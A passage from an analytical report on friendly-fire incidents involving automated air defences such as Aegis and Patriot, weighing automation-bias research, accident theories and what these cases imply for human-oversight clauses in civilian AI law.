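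The Navy's historians present this as fact. Ding writes only that it is possible, based on evidence that Dotterway gathered for a reconstruction of the accident. The theory would explain both the descent and the high speed. It would also explain why several people made the same mistake, since anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descending jet.

This explanation fits the coordinator's testimony less well. He said he reported a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. A jet landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman would presumably have been much further away, so he cannot have taken both the range and the altitude from its track. He may have combined the airliner's range with the jet's altitude, but that requires a further mistake. Crist's criticism of him is also incomplete, because it assumes that he had the airliner's data on his display. If he had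 called up track 4474 instead, he would have seen a real descent.

If the track number did mislead the crew, the computer contributed directly to the deaths by changing what the number referred to while people were still using it. Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted them to the change. Even so, this would be a weak example of automation bias, because someone who asks about 4474 and gets a plausible answer has no sign that anything is wrong.

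The display may have made any of these mistakes harder to notice. It showed the altitude as a number, but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems in the Vietnam War. He told Ding that he had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it.

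RCA's managers had reasonable objections. Display space was limited, more information could overload the operators, and the shape of the radar beam might make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the feature. After the accident, Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

The missing indicator is the best documented of the four explanations, since nobody disputes that it was missing, but it is only a partial explanation. The recorded heights imply a climb of between 1,000 and 2,000 feet a minute, while the coordinator's figure of 1,000 feet per mile, at a closing speed of five or six miles a minute, implies a dive of 5,000 to 6,000 feet a minute. After half a minute, the real aircraft and the reported one would have been at least 3,000 feet apart in height. Anyone who compared two readings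 would have seen the difference even without an indicator. But a single reading did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and few people had time to take a second.

The remaining possibility, a suggestion Ding reports, is that crew members mistook the airliner's range, which fell steadily as it approached, for its altitude. The coordinator's figure fits this suspiciously well. Someone who took 11 miles for 11,000 feet, and then 10 miles for 10,000, would think the aircraft was losing exactly 1,000 feet per mile. This is only suggestive, because 1,000 is also the kind of round number people shout under pressure, and a misread range would not explain the report of rising speed.

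These explanations can be combined. A crew expecting an attack would be quicker to accept a wrong altitude from any source, and they might have caught the error if they had seen an upward arrow. Fogarty's team never satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the tapes, and no later account has settled the matter.

### Was it a bias against the automation?

Kahn and colleagues contrast Aegis with Patriot to show that organisations can lead people to trust or distrust automation. They argue that although the two systems have very similar automatic functions, the Navy, unlike the Army, built its staffing and training around human decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and a Navy manual warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty. On this view, the Vincennes crew had learned to be sceptical of the system and failed to recognise correct information.

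They are right that the crew's main mistake was failing to use good data, but their evidence doesn't fully support their explanation. The manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the accident, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained this crew. They also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which, as Crowe explained, it could not do. Jones and Kahn and colleagues therefore make similar but opposite mistakes, since each claims that the computer determined what the aircraft was.

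Ding cites a Newsweek investigation that described the ship's tactical officer as uncomfortable with computers and quoted a colleague who said he used his screen to hold sticky notes. But an officer can neglect a display without distrusting it. The adviser who passed on the false report that the aircraft was descending never claimed to have doubted the readout; he had not looked at it, because he believed the people who were shouting. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues acknowledge Navy research that pointed to the interface, framing errors and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes).

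The person who most clearly trusted Aegis too much was David Carlson, the captain of another ship, the Sides. He saw the aircraft climbing steadily, detected none of an F-14's emissions, and concluded that it was an airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command says that he kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes's Aegis radar gave a better picture than his own. Aegis did have the right altitude, but the people using it got it wrong. Carlson's silence resembles the deference that critics of oversight clauses worry about, except that he deferred to the system's reputation without seeing its output.

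### What the critics can take from the case

The Vincennes case clearly supports the critics' first premise, since Rogers had full authority over the weapon and turned the key himself. It supports their second premise, that a person endorsed a machine error, only if one counts the stray IFF reading as a machine error or accepts the track-number theory. It gives little support to the third, automation bias. The best-established failure is that people under severe stress ignored or misread correct data, shown on displays that made the vital fact hard to see.

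The fact that people made the error would be a strong argument against human oversight if Aegis had advised against firing and Rogers had overruled it, but Aegis gave no such advice. It is also unclear whether a fully automatic ship would have spared the plane. In its automatic firing mode, Aegis attacked whatever met the parameters that officers had set. An aircraft that came from Iran, headed straight for the ship and did not respond to any warning might well have met them, depending on the altitude and speed the officers had chosen.

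The case does support the critics' weaker conclusion that human review alone is not enough. It also suggests what a reviewer would have needed to be useful. Crowe recommended showing altitude trends on the main screen, providing a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and having senior officers confirm or reject important reports, especially any that arrived just before firing.

The officials were less willing to hold anyone to that standard. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer was criticized for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. The papers attached to Fogarty's report show that Crist had censured an officer, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure after Crowe advised against it.

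## What has air-defence research found about supervising automation?

An inquiry into one accident cannot show how often crews miss a computer's mistakes, or what would help them catch more. Researchers have studied both questions by observing Patriot units and putting naval teams through demanding exercises. More recently, they have run survey experiments in which cadets or members of the public identify aircraft with a computer's advice. The studies of real operators include few controlled comparisons, and the large controlled experiments used people who had never worked in air defence.

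### The Patriot Vigilance Project

The Patriot shootdowns prompted Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, to ask in a 2004 email, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described a crew's work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The email reached John Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory, who led what became the Patriot Vigilance Project.

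*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the project and reviews the Army's earlier human-factors work on the system. Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate. Vane wanted the team to find out how the air-defence branch had reached a point where incidents like the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct the shootdowns again.

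In the team's explanation, designers first automated functions without working out what this left for the operators to do or whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and training courses and operating procedures did not warn about it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made its users even more confident in the system. Crews practised routines rather than judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Automation bias was the last in this chain of causes, and Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much.

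The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the software's classification errors, but according to Hawley nobody had tested this. A legislator who relies on a human reviewer to catch a computer's mistakes makes the same assumption.

The project was a case study with no comparison group, and Hawley already had strong views on the subject. He had written a working paper in 1992 on the human problems of automated air defence, and had argued for caution with Patriot's automatic mode. A senior warrant officer who had worked on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. A prediction written 11 years in advance is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. But Hawley predicted the kinds of error to expect, and he concedes that his field is very weak at forecasting how many there will be or when.

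Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, the project team watched a Patriot unit prepare for a test of new software that addressed many of the faults found in 2003. The Army was also trying out a larger command post because it no longer thought two people in a van should run an engagement. The larger team would have to work fast. Hawley puts the time available in the Tornado case at under ten seconds, while the British board estimated about a minute.

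The unit completed its training events without reaching its performance objectives. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". New software and an extra layer of command did not solve the problem by themselves, but the test is weak evidence of whether they would have helped a well-prepared crew. Hawley warned that poor training undermined the test as a measure of the new arrangements. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

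### "A de facto fully automated system"

For about 20 years, American policy had required "positive human control" over systems such as Patriot. Hawley complained that nobody had clearly defined the phrase and that officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

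A crew can improve on the computer's decisions only if it can sometimes tell when they are wrong. Soldiers who have learned a sequence of steps, but little about how the software classifies targets, have no good basis for rejecting a classification. Even in semi-automatic mode, where they must authorise each launch, they will usually approve the same targets that the computer would have fired at without them.

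Critics of oversight clauses can cite Hawley's conclusion, but it applies only to inadequately trained crews. They get more support from his next remark, in which he says he is no longer sure what adequate training would mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, more training would reduce the problem but not remove it. His view is an expert's judgement after 35 years with the system, not a measured failure rate, and it concerns people who must watch for long periods and then act within seconds.

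He gives several reasons for his pessimism. Like Bainbridge, he notes that operators' attention fades and that they need time to catch up with events. Simulators help less than one might expect because instructors struggle to reproduce the extreme situations in which skilled intervention matters most. The Army also routinely moves soldiers to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning that it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators are supposed to handle those situations, but he argues that rote drills make operators brittle in the same way. Crews trained this way will perform well in routine cases, where the computer needs little help, but badly in the unusual cases they are there to handle.

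He calls the result the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, borrowing the phrase from the design researcher Donald Norman. The machine still needs people to step in, but they cannot do so reliably enough. Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter manufacturer Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense how designers end up there. When they do not know how to automate something, he said, "we just hand the control back to the human being", even if that person may have no chance of success. Bainbridge had made much the same point about process plants more than 30 years earlier.

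Hawley does not propose removing the crew. He wants users to accept that the system is fallible and to learn from experience when to trust it. He also wants trainers to use hard cases, and developers to test prototypes with expert operators while the design can still change. After 2003, the Army started teaching crews to query the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley still thought the training was too short, and he reported that errors like those of 2003 recurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

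### Air defence beyond Patriot

Most of this evidence concerns one weapon and comes from one researcher. Bode and Watts (2021) looked more broadly in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cataloguing 28 air-defence systems and analysing several well-known failures. Drone Wars UK (2021), the campaign group that co-published the report, cites an estimate that 89 states operate some kind of air-defence system.

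Their central claim, as Bode summarised it in 2021, is that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in specific situations. Patriot's history fits this description, because control shifted without anyone having to decide that operators should stop making the real decisions. According to Hawley, its crews moved gradually from controlling the system to supervising it as engineers added automation to deal with more difficult threats.

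Bode and Watts also argue that existing practice sets a bad precedent for what counts as meaningful control. A regulator who adopts current practice as the standard may approve a role in which operators have already lost most of their control. The catalogue of automated functions is weaker evidence about how well operators perform, because it does not show how often crews catch errors. The case studies cannot provide a failure rate either, because Bode and Watts analysed prominent failures.

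### Naval teams and missile planners under pressure

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers analysed what members of experienced naval teams said to one another. The teams mostly compared the features of an unknown contact with patterns they already knew, then chose from a set of planned responses. Short deadlines and ambiguous information made them more prone to confirmation bias and to fixating on a single task.

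The teams also sometimes lost track of the situation, often because memory and attention are limited. People confused track numbers, for example recalling 7003 as 7033. This makes it slightly more plausible that the Vincennes crew asked about the wrong track, although under that theory they remembered the old number correctly and the computer had reassigned it to another aircraft.

TADMUS is useful because its participants were trained and experienced but still made errors. Those errors look more like the ones made on the Vincennes than like automation bias. A team may fixate on one contact or forget a number whether or not it trusts the computer, so teaching it to distrust the computer would not prevent these errors.

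In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has given them a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010) reports an experiment on planning Tomahawk cruise missile strikes, which tested the related hypothesis that people in a hurry rely more on automation to cope with the extra workload. Participants used the automated planner significantly more often when time was short, but their overall strategy for solving the problem showed no statistically significant change.

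This only partly supports Cummings. Someone who uses a calculator more when rushed is not biased towards it if the calculator is right. To show over-reliance, an experimenter has to give people wrong advice and see whether they follow it.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

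Each participant decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a short guide to its features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came either from a "human analyst" or from an "AI algorithm", which the instructions described as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

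Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 percent of the time. The researchers focused on how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured by combining familiarity, experience and a short quiz. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

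The curve is suggestive, but it does not measure over-reliance directly, because switching is appropriate when the advice is correct. The descending part is also based on few people. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

The participants also did barely better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where tossing a coin would average 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even from a source of unknown quality. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how often trained radar operators abandon well-founded judgements.

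### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture.

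| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Share of easier AI rounds in which they switched to follow wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of easier AI rounds classed as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the third row are higher because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background and beliefs about AI. On either measure, the cadets followed the machine's wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to evidence of the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference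 to them.

The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft and had more reason to stick with their answers. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability. West Point also selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the two groups answered three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and the other after.

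The result still counts against the view that over-reliance is equally strong in everybody. Even among the public, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was under one in five. But we can't infer from these figures how a Patriot crew would behave after a long night watching a radar screen, because the cadets were students who looked at still pictures for a median of 12 minutes and knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

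### What raises and lowers over-reliance

People check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. The West Point paper quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate machine can still be safer for the people affected by the decisions. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users follow a fifth of its errors, while another is wrong in 1 percent of cases and its users follow four fifths. The first leads to 20 uncaught errors per 1,000 cases, and the second to eight.

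What people are told about an aid also affects how readily they follow it. Participants in the nine-country survey switched slightly more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. For an AI adviser, the increase was just under two percentage points. That response is sensible if the description is true, but Patriot crews received similar assurances about a system that had misclassified tracks in the Army's own tests.

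The evidence on time pressure and workload is less consistent. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in response to an AI adviser when the rounds were harder. But the harder rounds had a shorter time limit (seven seconds instead of ten), used pictures that hid more of the aircraft, and always came last, so any of these differences could have caused the increase. In Sinaiko's much older study, which Bainbridge cited, operators overrode the computer more often when they were busy. Under a heavy workload, people may use whichever method they find quicker, and that may not be the machine's.

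Skill at the task seems to protect people somewhat. Survey respondents who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after advice from an AI, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. General knowledge of AI is a less reliable safeguard, since respondents with a little of it changed their answers more often. An employer who gives reviewers a one-hour introduction to AI may therefore achieve less than one who teaches them to assess files without AI. Expertise also has limits. Kahn and colleagues compared aircraft cockpits and found that interface design contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

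Designers can also choose how much of the work an aid does. It might display an aircraft's status and leave the conclusion to the operator, or it might recommend an action. Laboratory experiments compared three aids with different degrees of automation. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, but people had particular trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated one. These results give only limited support to the idea that operators defer more to a recommendation, which they can accept without thinking about the evidence. Replacing a recommendation with a status display might preserve operators' skills without making them more sceptical.

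Cummings and Guerlain mapped the separate steps and decisions of an operator of the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile to find where automation would help. They considered it equally important to find where designers should not use it.

### When people trust the machine too little

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when there is good reason to think it reliable. The West Point researchers concluded that it was far more common than automation bias among both cadets and the public, and that the cadets were no better at avoiding it. If so, whatever made the cadets less likely to accept wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

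But the figure of about 45 percent is probably much too high. If 702 people each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, about 1,560 rounds would have involved AI advice. The same calculation gives 524 for the cadets. The researchers analysed 1,592 and 516 rounds, which is very close to these estimates and suggests that they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

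Relying too little on automation can still be deadly in air defence. Hawley has doubts about Patriot's automatic mode, but he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Operators who insist on examining each missile could be overwhelmed, and some missiles would get through.

Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy still expects them to monitor the launch closely. Kahn adds that armed forces might manage automation better than companies do, because they have unusual power to train their users and control how they work. Hawley's account of Patriot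 suggests that an army can have that power for decades and use it poorly.

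## Were operators, organisations or designers at fault?

The term "automation bias" describes what a crew did at the screen, but does not explain why they had bad information, little training and a minute to decide. Accident researchers offer three explanations that look at earlier causes. Some accidents may be unavoidable in very complex systems, some might have been prevented by a better-run organisation, and some may result from design faults that no crew could correct. In *Machine Failing*, Ding compares all three explanations and argues that scholars have neglected the role of designers.

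### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accidents theory in a 1984 book. In a complex system, many parts interact at once, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresees. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that a fault can spread before anyone understands it. Fast-moving trouble calls for central control, but complex problems need decisions from people on the spot who understand the equipment. No organisation can fully satisfy both demands, so some accidents will happen however competent the staff are.

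Ding cites a false alarm in 1979, when American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation. Someone had inserted training data just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. By a further coincidence, the last block of incoming messages was numbered 001 and the training data began at 002.

If air-defence accidents are like this, neither a human reviewer nor a clearer display will reliably prevent them. A legislator would have to decide whether to allow the system at all, or require enough delay for people to stop or reverse what it does. Patriot is tightly coupled, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but most civilian decisions are not. A welfare office can hold a letter for a week and pay back money it wrongly withheld, so the theory gives much less reason to expect unavoidable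 disasters there.

High reliability organisations theory is more optimistic. Researchers who studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines found excellent safety records despite complicated, interdependent technology. They credited a culture in which people learn from failures and defer to experienced operators, and in which authority can move between headquarters and the front line. Experienced staff can also depart from procedure when following it would lead to disaster. On this view, the Patriot crews failed because the Army had not given them the experience to do that. The legal remedy would then be to make the deployer responsible for training, staffing and acting on reports of trouble.

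As Ding points out, many of those naval studies covered operations outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. A lender that pays its reviewers by the file is not much like a carrier's flight deck in peacetime, because its reviewers can earn more by working faster, even if they check less carefully.

### Ding's theory: operators heard too late

Ding calls his own explanation software development lifecycle theory. The American military has typically bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system. Operators have little say until testing, when changes are expensive. He cites an estimate, based on military aviation mishaps, that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage.

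Ding says that when designers consult operators late, they produce confusing interfaces, miss hazards that come from how people really use the equipment, and leave known faults in place because it is too late to rework the design. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already spent the money, so it issued the interface to soldiers anyway.

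In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they wrongly doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that neither of the older theories explains this failure. He is right that the cause was well understood, but a well-run organisation could have ordered crews to restart the computer regularly, which would presumably have prevented the error.

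He uses process tracing, which means following the chain of decisions in a single case and checking it against what each theory predicts. He first looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have overcome. He then asks whether the development process had earlier caused the complexity or the helpless operators that the other theories describe. He mostly chose accidents that other scholars had blamed on complexity or poor training, which makes the test of his theory harder. He also interviewed engineers and officials, because the military officers who usually staff accident boards tend to avoid implicating the people who bought the system.

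The strongest evidence comes from the Patriot case. In a passage Ding quotes, Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, says the Army neither corrected known classification errors, including mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, nor covered them in training. The Tornado's crew died because of this mistake. It was foreseeable, so normal accidents theory explains it badly.

Training might have helped. Ding thinks even experienced operators could have done little, because they had too little time and information to overrule the classification. But if Riggs's sources are right, two Patriot crews held their fire against false missile symbols in the same war. A crew that knew about the fault might at least have considered that the apparent missile was an aircraft.

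The evidence on the Vincennes is weaker. Jaffe, the engineer who had wanted an indicator for climb and descent, told Ding that RCA would send the Navy a requirements document and get "one meeting of a few hours" in return. Congress's auditors had also criticized the Aegis trials because crews could work out roughly when, from where and in what form the next threat would come. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have affected the answers. But their criticism does not show that more realistic trials would have led RCA to include the indicator, and RCA's managers had sensible reasons for leaving it out. Ding also counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in Fogarty's report and none to RCA, which shows where the investigators looked but does not establish whether RCA was to blame.

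In a third case, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. When the ship's touch-screen steering was in backup mode, crew at different stations could take control, which led to confusion about who had it. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own human-factors experts. The captain often used backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. His freedom to work around the system increased the danger, although high reliability theorists usually consider such freedom good for safety. Investigators also found that the crew were exhausted and poorly trained, so the design was not the only cause.

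Ding concedes that his cases have several overlapping causes and that he studied only American ones, because he needed access to people and archives. He also accepts that the "ghost tracks" behind the Navy F/A-18 shootdown fit normal accidents theory better than his own. His one success story is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force team had built it with constant feedback from users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. But that was a single mission, and a failure would have sent a plane to the wrong airfield, which is less serious than firing a missile at a friendly aircraft.

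Ding's cases can show how a particular fault went uncorrected until it killed someone, but not how much safer the alternative to a waterfall process is. If most American military software came from a waterfall process, so did most of the software that never contributed to an accident.

### The same technology in two services

Kahn and colleagues, comparing Patriot and Aegis, put more weight on the organisation that uses the system. If the technology is nearly the same, differences in the human role should come from the Army and the Navy.

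| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only when a person acts | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
| Doctrine | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Preference for decisions by sailors |
| Who identifies a track | A small crew, often relying on the computer | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
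| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Continuous training that stresses the sailor's responsibility and possible equipment faults |

The comparison shows that organisations can give people very different jobs around similar software. A law that regulated only the product would not address these differences. For example, one deployer might assign five trained people to the software, while another might assign one tired clerk.

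Kahn and colleagues' argument is much less convincing as an explanation of why the accidents happened. They rely on two Patriot shootdowns from 2003 and one Aegis shootdown from 1988, and don't count how often crews in either service made the right decision. The two systems also had different jobs. Patriot was meant to stop ballistic missiles, so the Army may have preferred automatic mode because of the threat rather than its culture. Kahn and colleagues themselves note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

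The Navy was not consistently sceptical either. The 1991 manual warns sailors about faulty IFF equipment, but it also says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who believed the warning could still follow the manual and shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

### The USS Gettysburg

A more recent Aegis accident allows a better test. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group that was attacking the ships that night.

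TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation at length. The cruiser's IFF equipment had failed in several ways during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also failed repeatedly. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having equipment trouble. Air Force Times' *five minutes of chaos how the navy shot down its own jet* (2025) adds that the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

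This does not fit the idea that the Navy has taught its people to doubt machines. The crew relied on broken equipment, but nobody had told them it was broken, so it is hard to call their reliance bias. A warning light on the display might have helped more than general scepticism.

Crew members had been noticing the IFF and Link 16 faults for weeks, which suggests that this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, even though many things went wrong at once. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly called this accident, and three others in the same deployment, preventable. Perrow's followers could answer that the Navy knew about the separate faults but not how they would combine, and that every accident looks preventable afterwards. But that reply would cover almost any accident with more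 than one cause, which makes the theory hard to test.

High reliability theory fits this case well. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. One official complained to investigators that the ships never had time to find out what did not work and try something else. The responsible watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" within the group, Air Force Times reports.

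The software contributed as well. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", not confined to cruisers, and another said that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. This partly supports Ding, but neither officer explained how the faults got into the software or whether sailors could have caught them earlier in its development. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion, but does not mention software.

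The investigators concluded that the captain, whom the Navy had relieved of command in January 2025, made the wrong decision to fire given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Operators, commanders and software suppliers can therefore share the blame for a single missile launch.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern Time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

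No investigation appears to have published a cause, so the case cannot yet support any of the theories. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that early inquiries pointed to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who may have misidentified the jets, though investigators were also looking at ground-based systems. If a pilot did shoot them down, the incident would be weak evidence about people who supervise automated air defence.

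An Iranian drone attack in Kuwait the same day shows a different limit of human review. It killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the Army's review found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. Operators therefore had no alert to review. Similarly, a caseworker who checks only the benefit claims that software has flagged cannot catch the ones it missed.

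### From blame to legal duties

The Patriot's confusion of aircraft with missiles and the Gettysburg's IFF failures are the best evidence for duties on designers and organisations. In both cases, people knew of a problem before the accident, but the crew at the screen did not know about it or could not see it. A useful law would require providers to test a system with the people who will supervise it while the design can still change, to tell users about known errors, and to make the display show when an information source has failed. It would also require deployers to provide enough trained staff and to act on their complaints.

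Some oversight clauses, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, already put a design duty on the provider. Merely requiring a human reviewer would have changed nothing in the Patriot van, which already had one. Such a requirement also makes it easy to blame the person nearest the controls. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the organisations that had developed the navigation system faced no comparable consequences, as Ding notes.

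Critics of oversight clauses can still reasonably reply that civilian agencies may buy software with as little input from their caseworkers as the Army had from its missile crews. The design explanation weakens the claim that people everywhere defer to machines, but if agencies do buy software this way, it also makes it more likely that civilian reviewers are in a similar position to the crews. A duty to test will not be enough by itself either. As early as 1983, congressional auditors reported that the Army had gone ahead with Patriot's production even though tests had identified major problems.

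## How did the military cases enter the debate on civilian AI law?

The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns reached writers on civilian AI law by different routes. Jones opened her 2015 law-review article with the Vincennes. The Patriot shootdowns became a standard example in the argument over autonomous weapons, and policy researchers later used them in advice on AI in general. But critics can argue against oversight clauses without mentioning either, as Green (2022) does in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, one of the most detailed cases against such clauses.

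### Jones's five case studies

Jones discusses the Vincennes in only a couple of sentences and cites one source for it, a 1993 article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. Her main evidence, which doesn't include the Vincennes, is five case studies in which lawmakers or courts dealt with automation by adding a person to a process or removing one. She argues that this backfired in each case.

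| Case | What lawmakers or courts did | What Jones says went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Railway safety | An 1893 Act of Congress required automatic couplers on freight cars, a job workers had done by hand | Deaths and injuries among railway workers rose |
| Warrantless searches | Courts tended to hold that no search takes place until a person sees the information | Agencies could gather data on a huge scale as long as nobody looked at it |
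| Traffic enforcement | Some states let cameras catch drivers who ran red lights | Drivers braked differently, and rear-end collisions increased |
| Robocalls | Congress and regulators restricted automated calls more tightly than calls dialled by people | Unwanted calls continued, and poorer political candidates lost a cheap way to reach voters |
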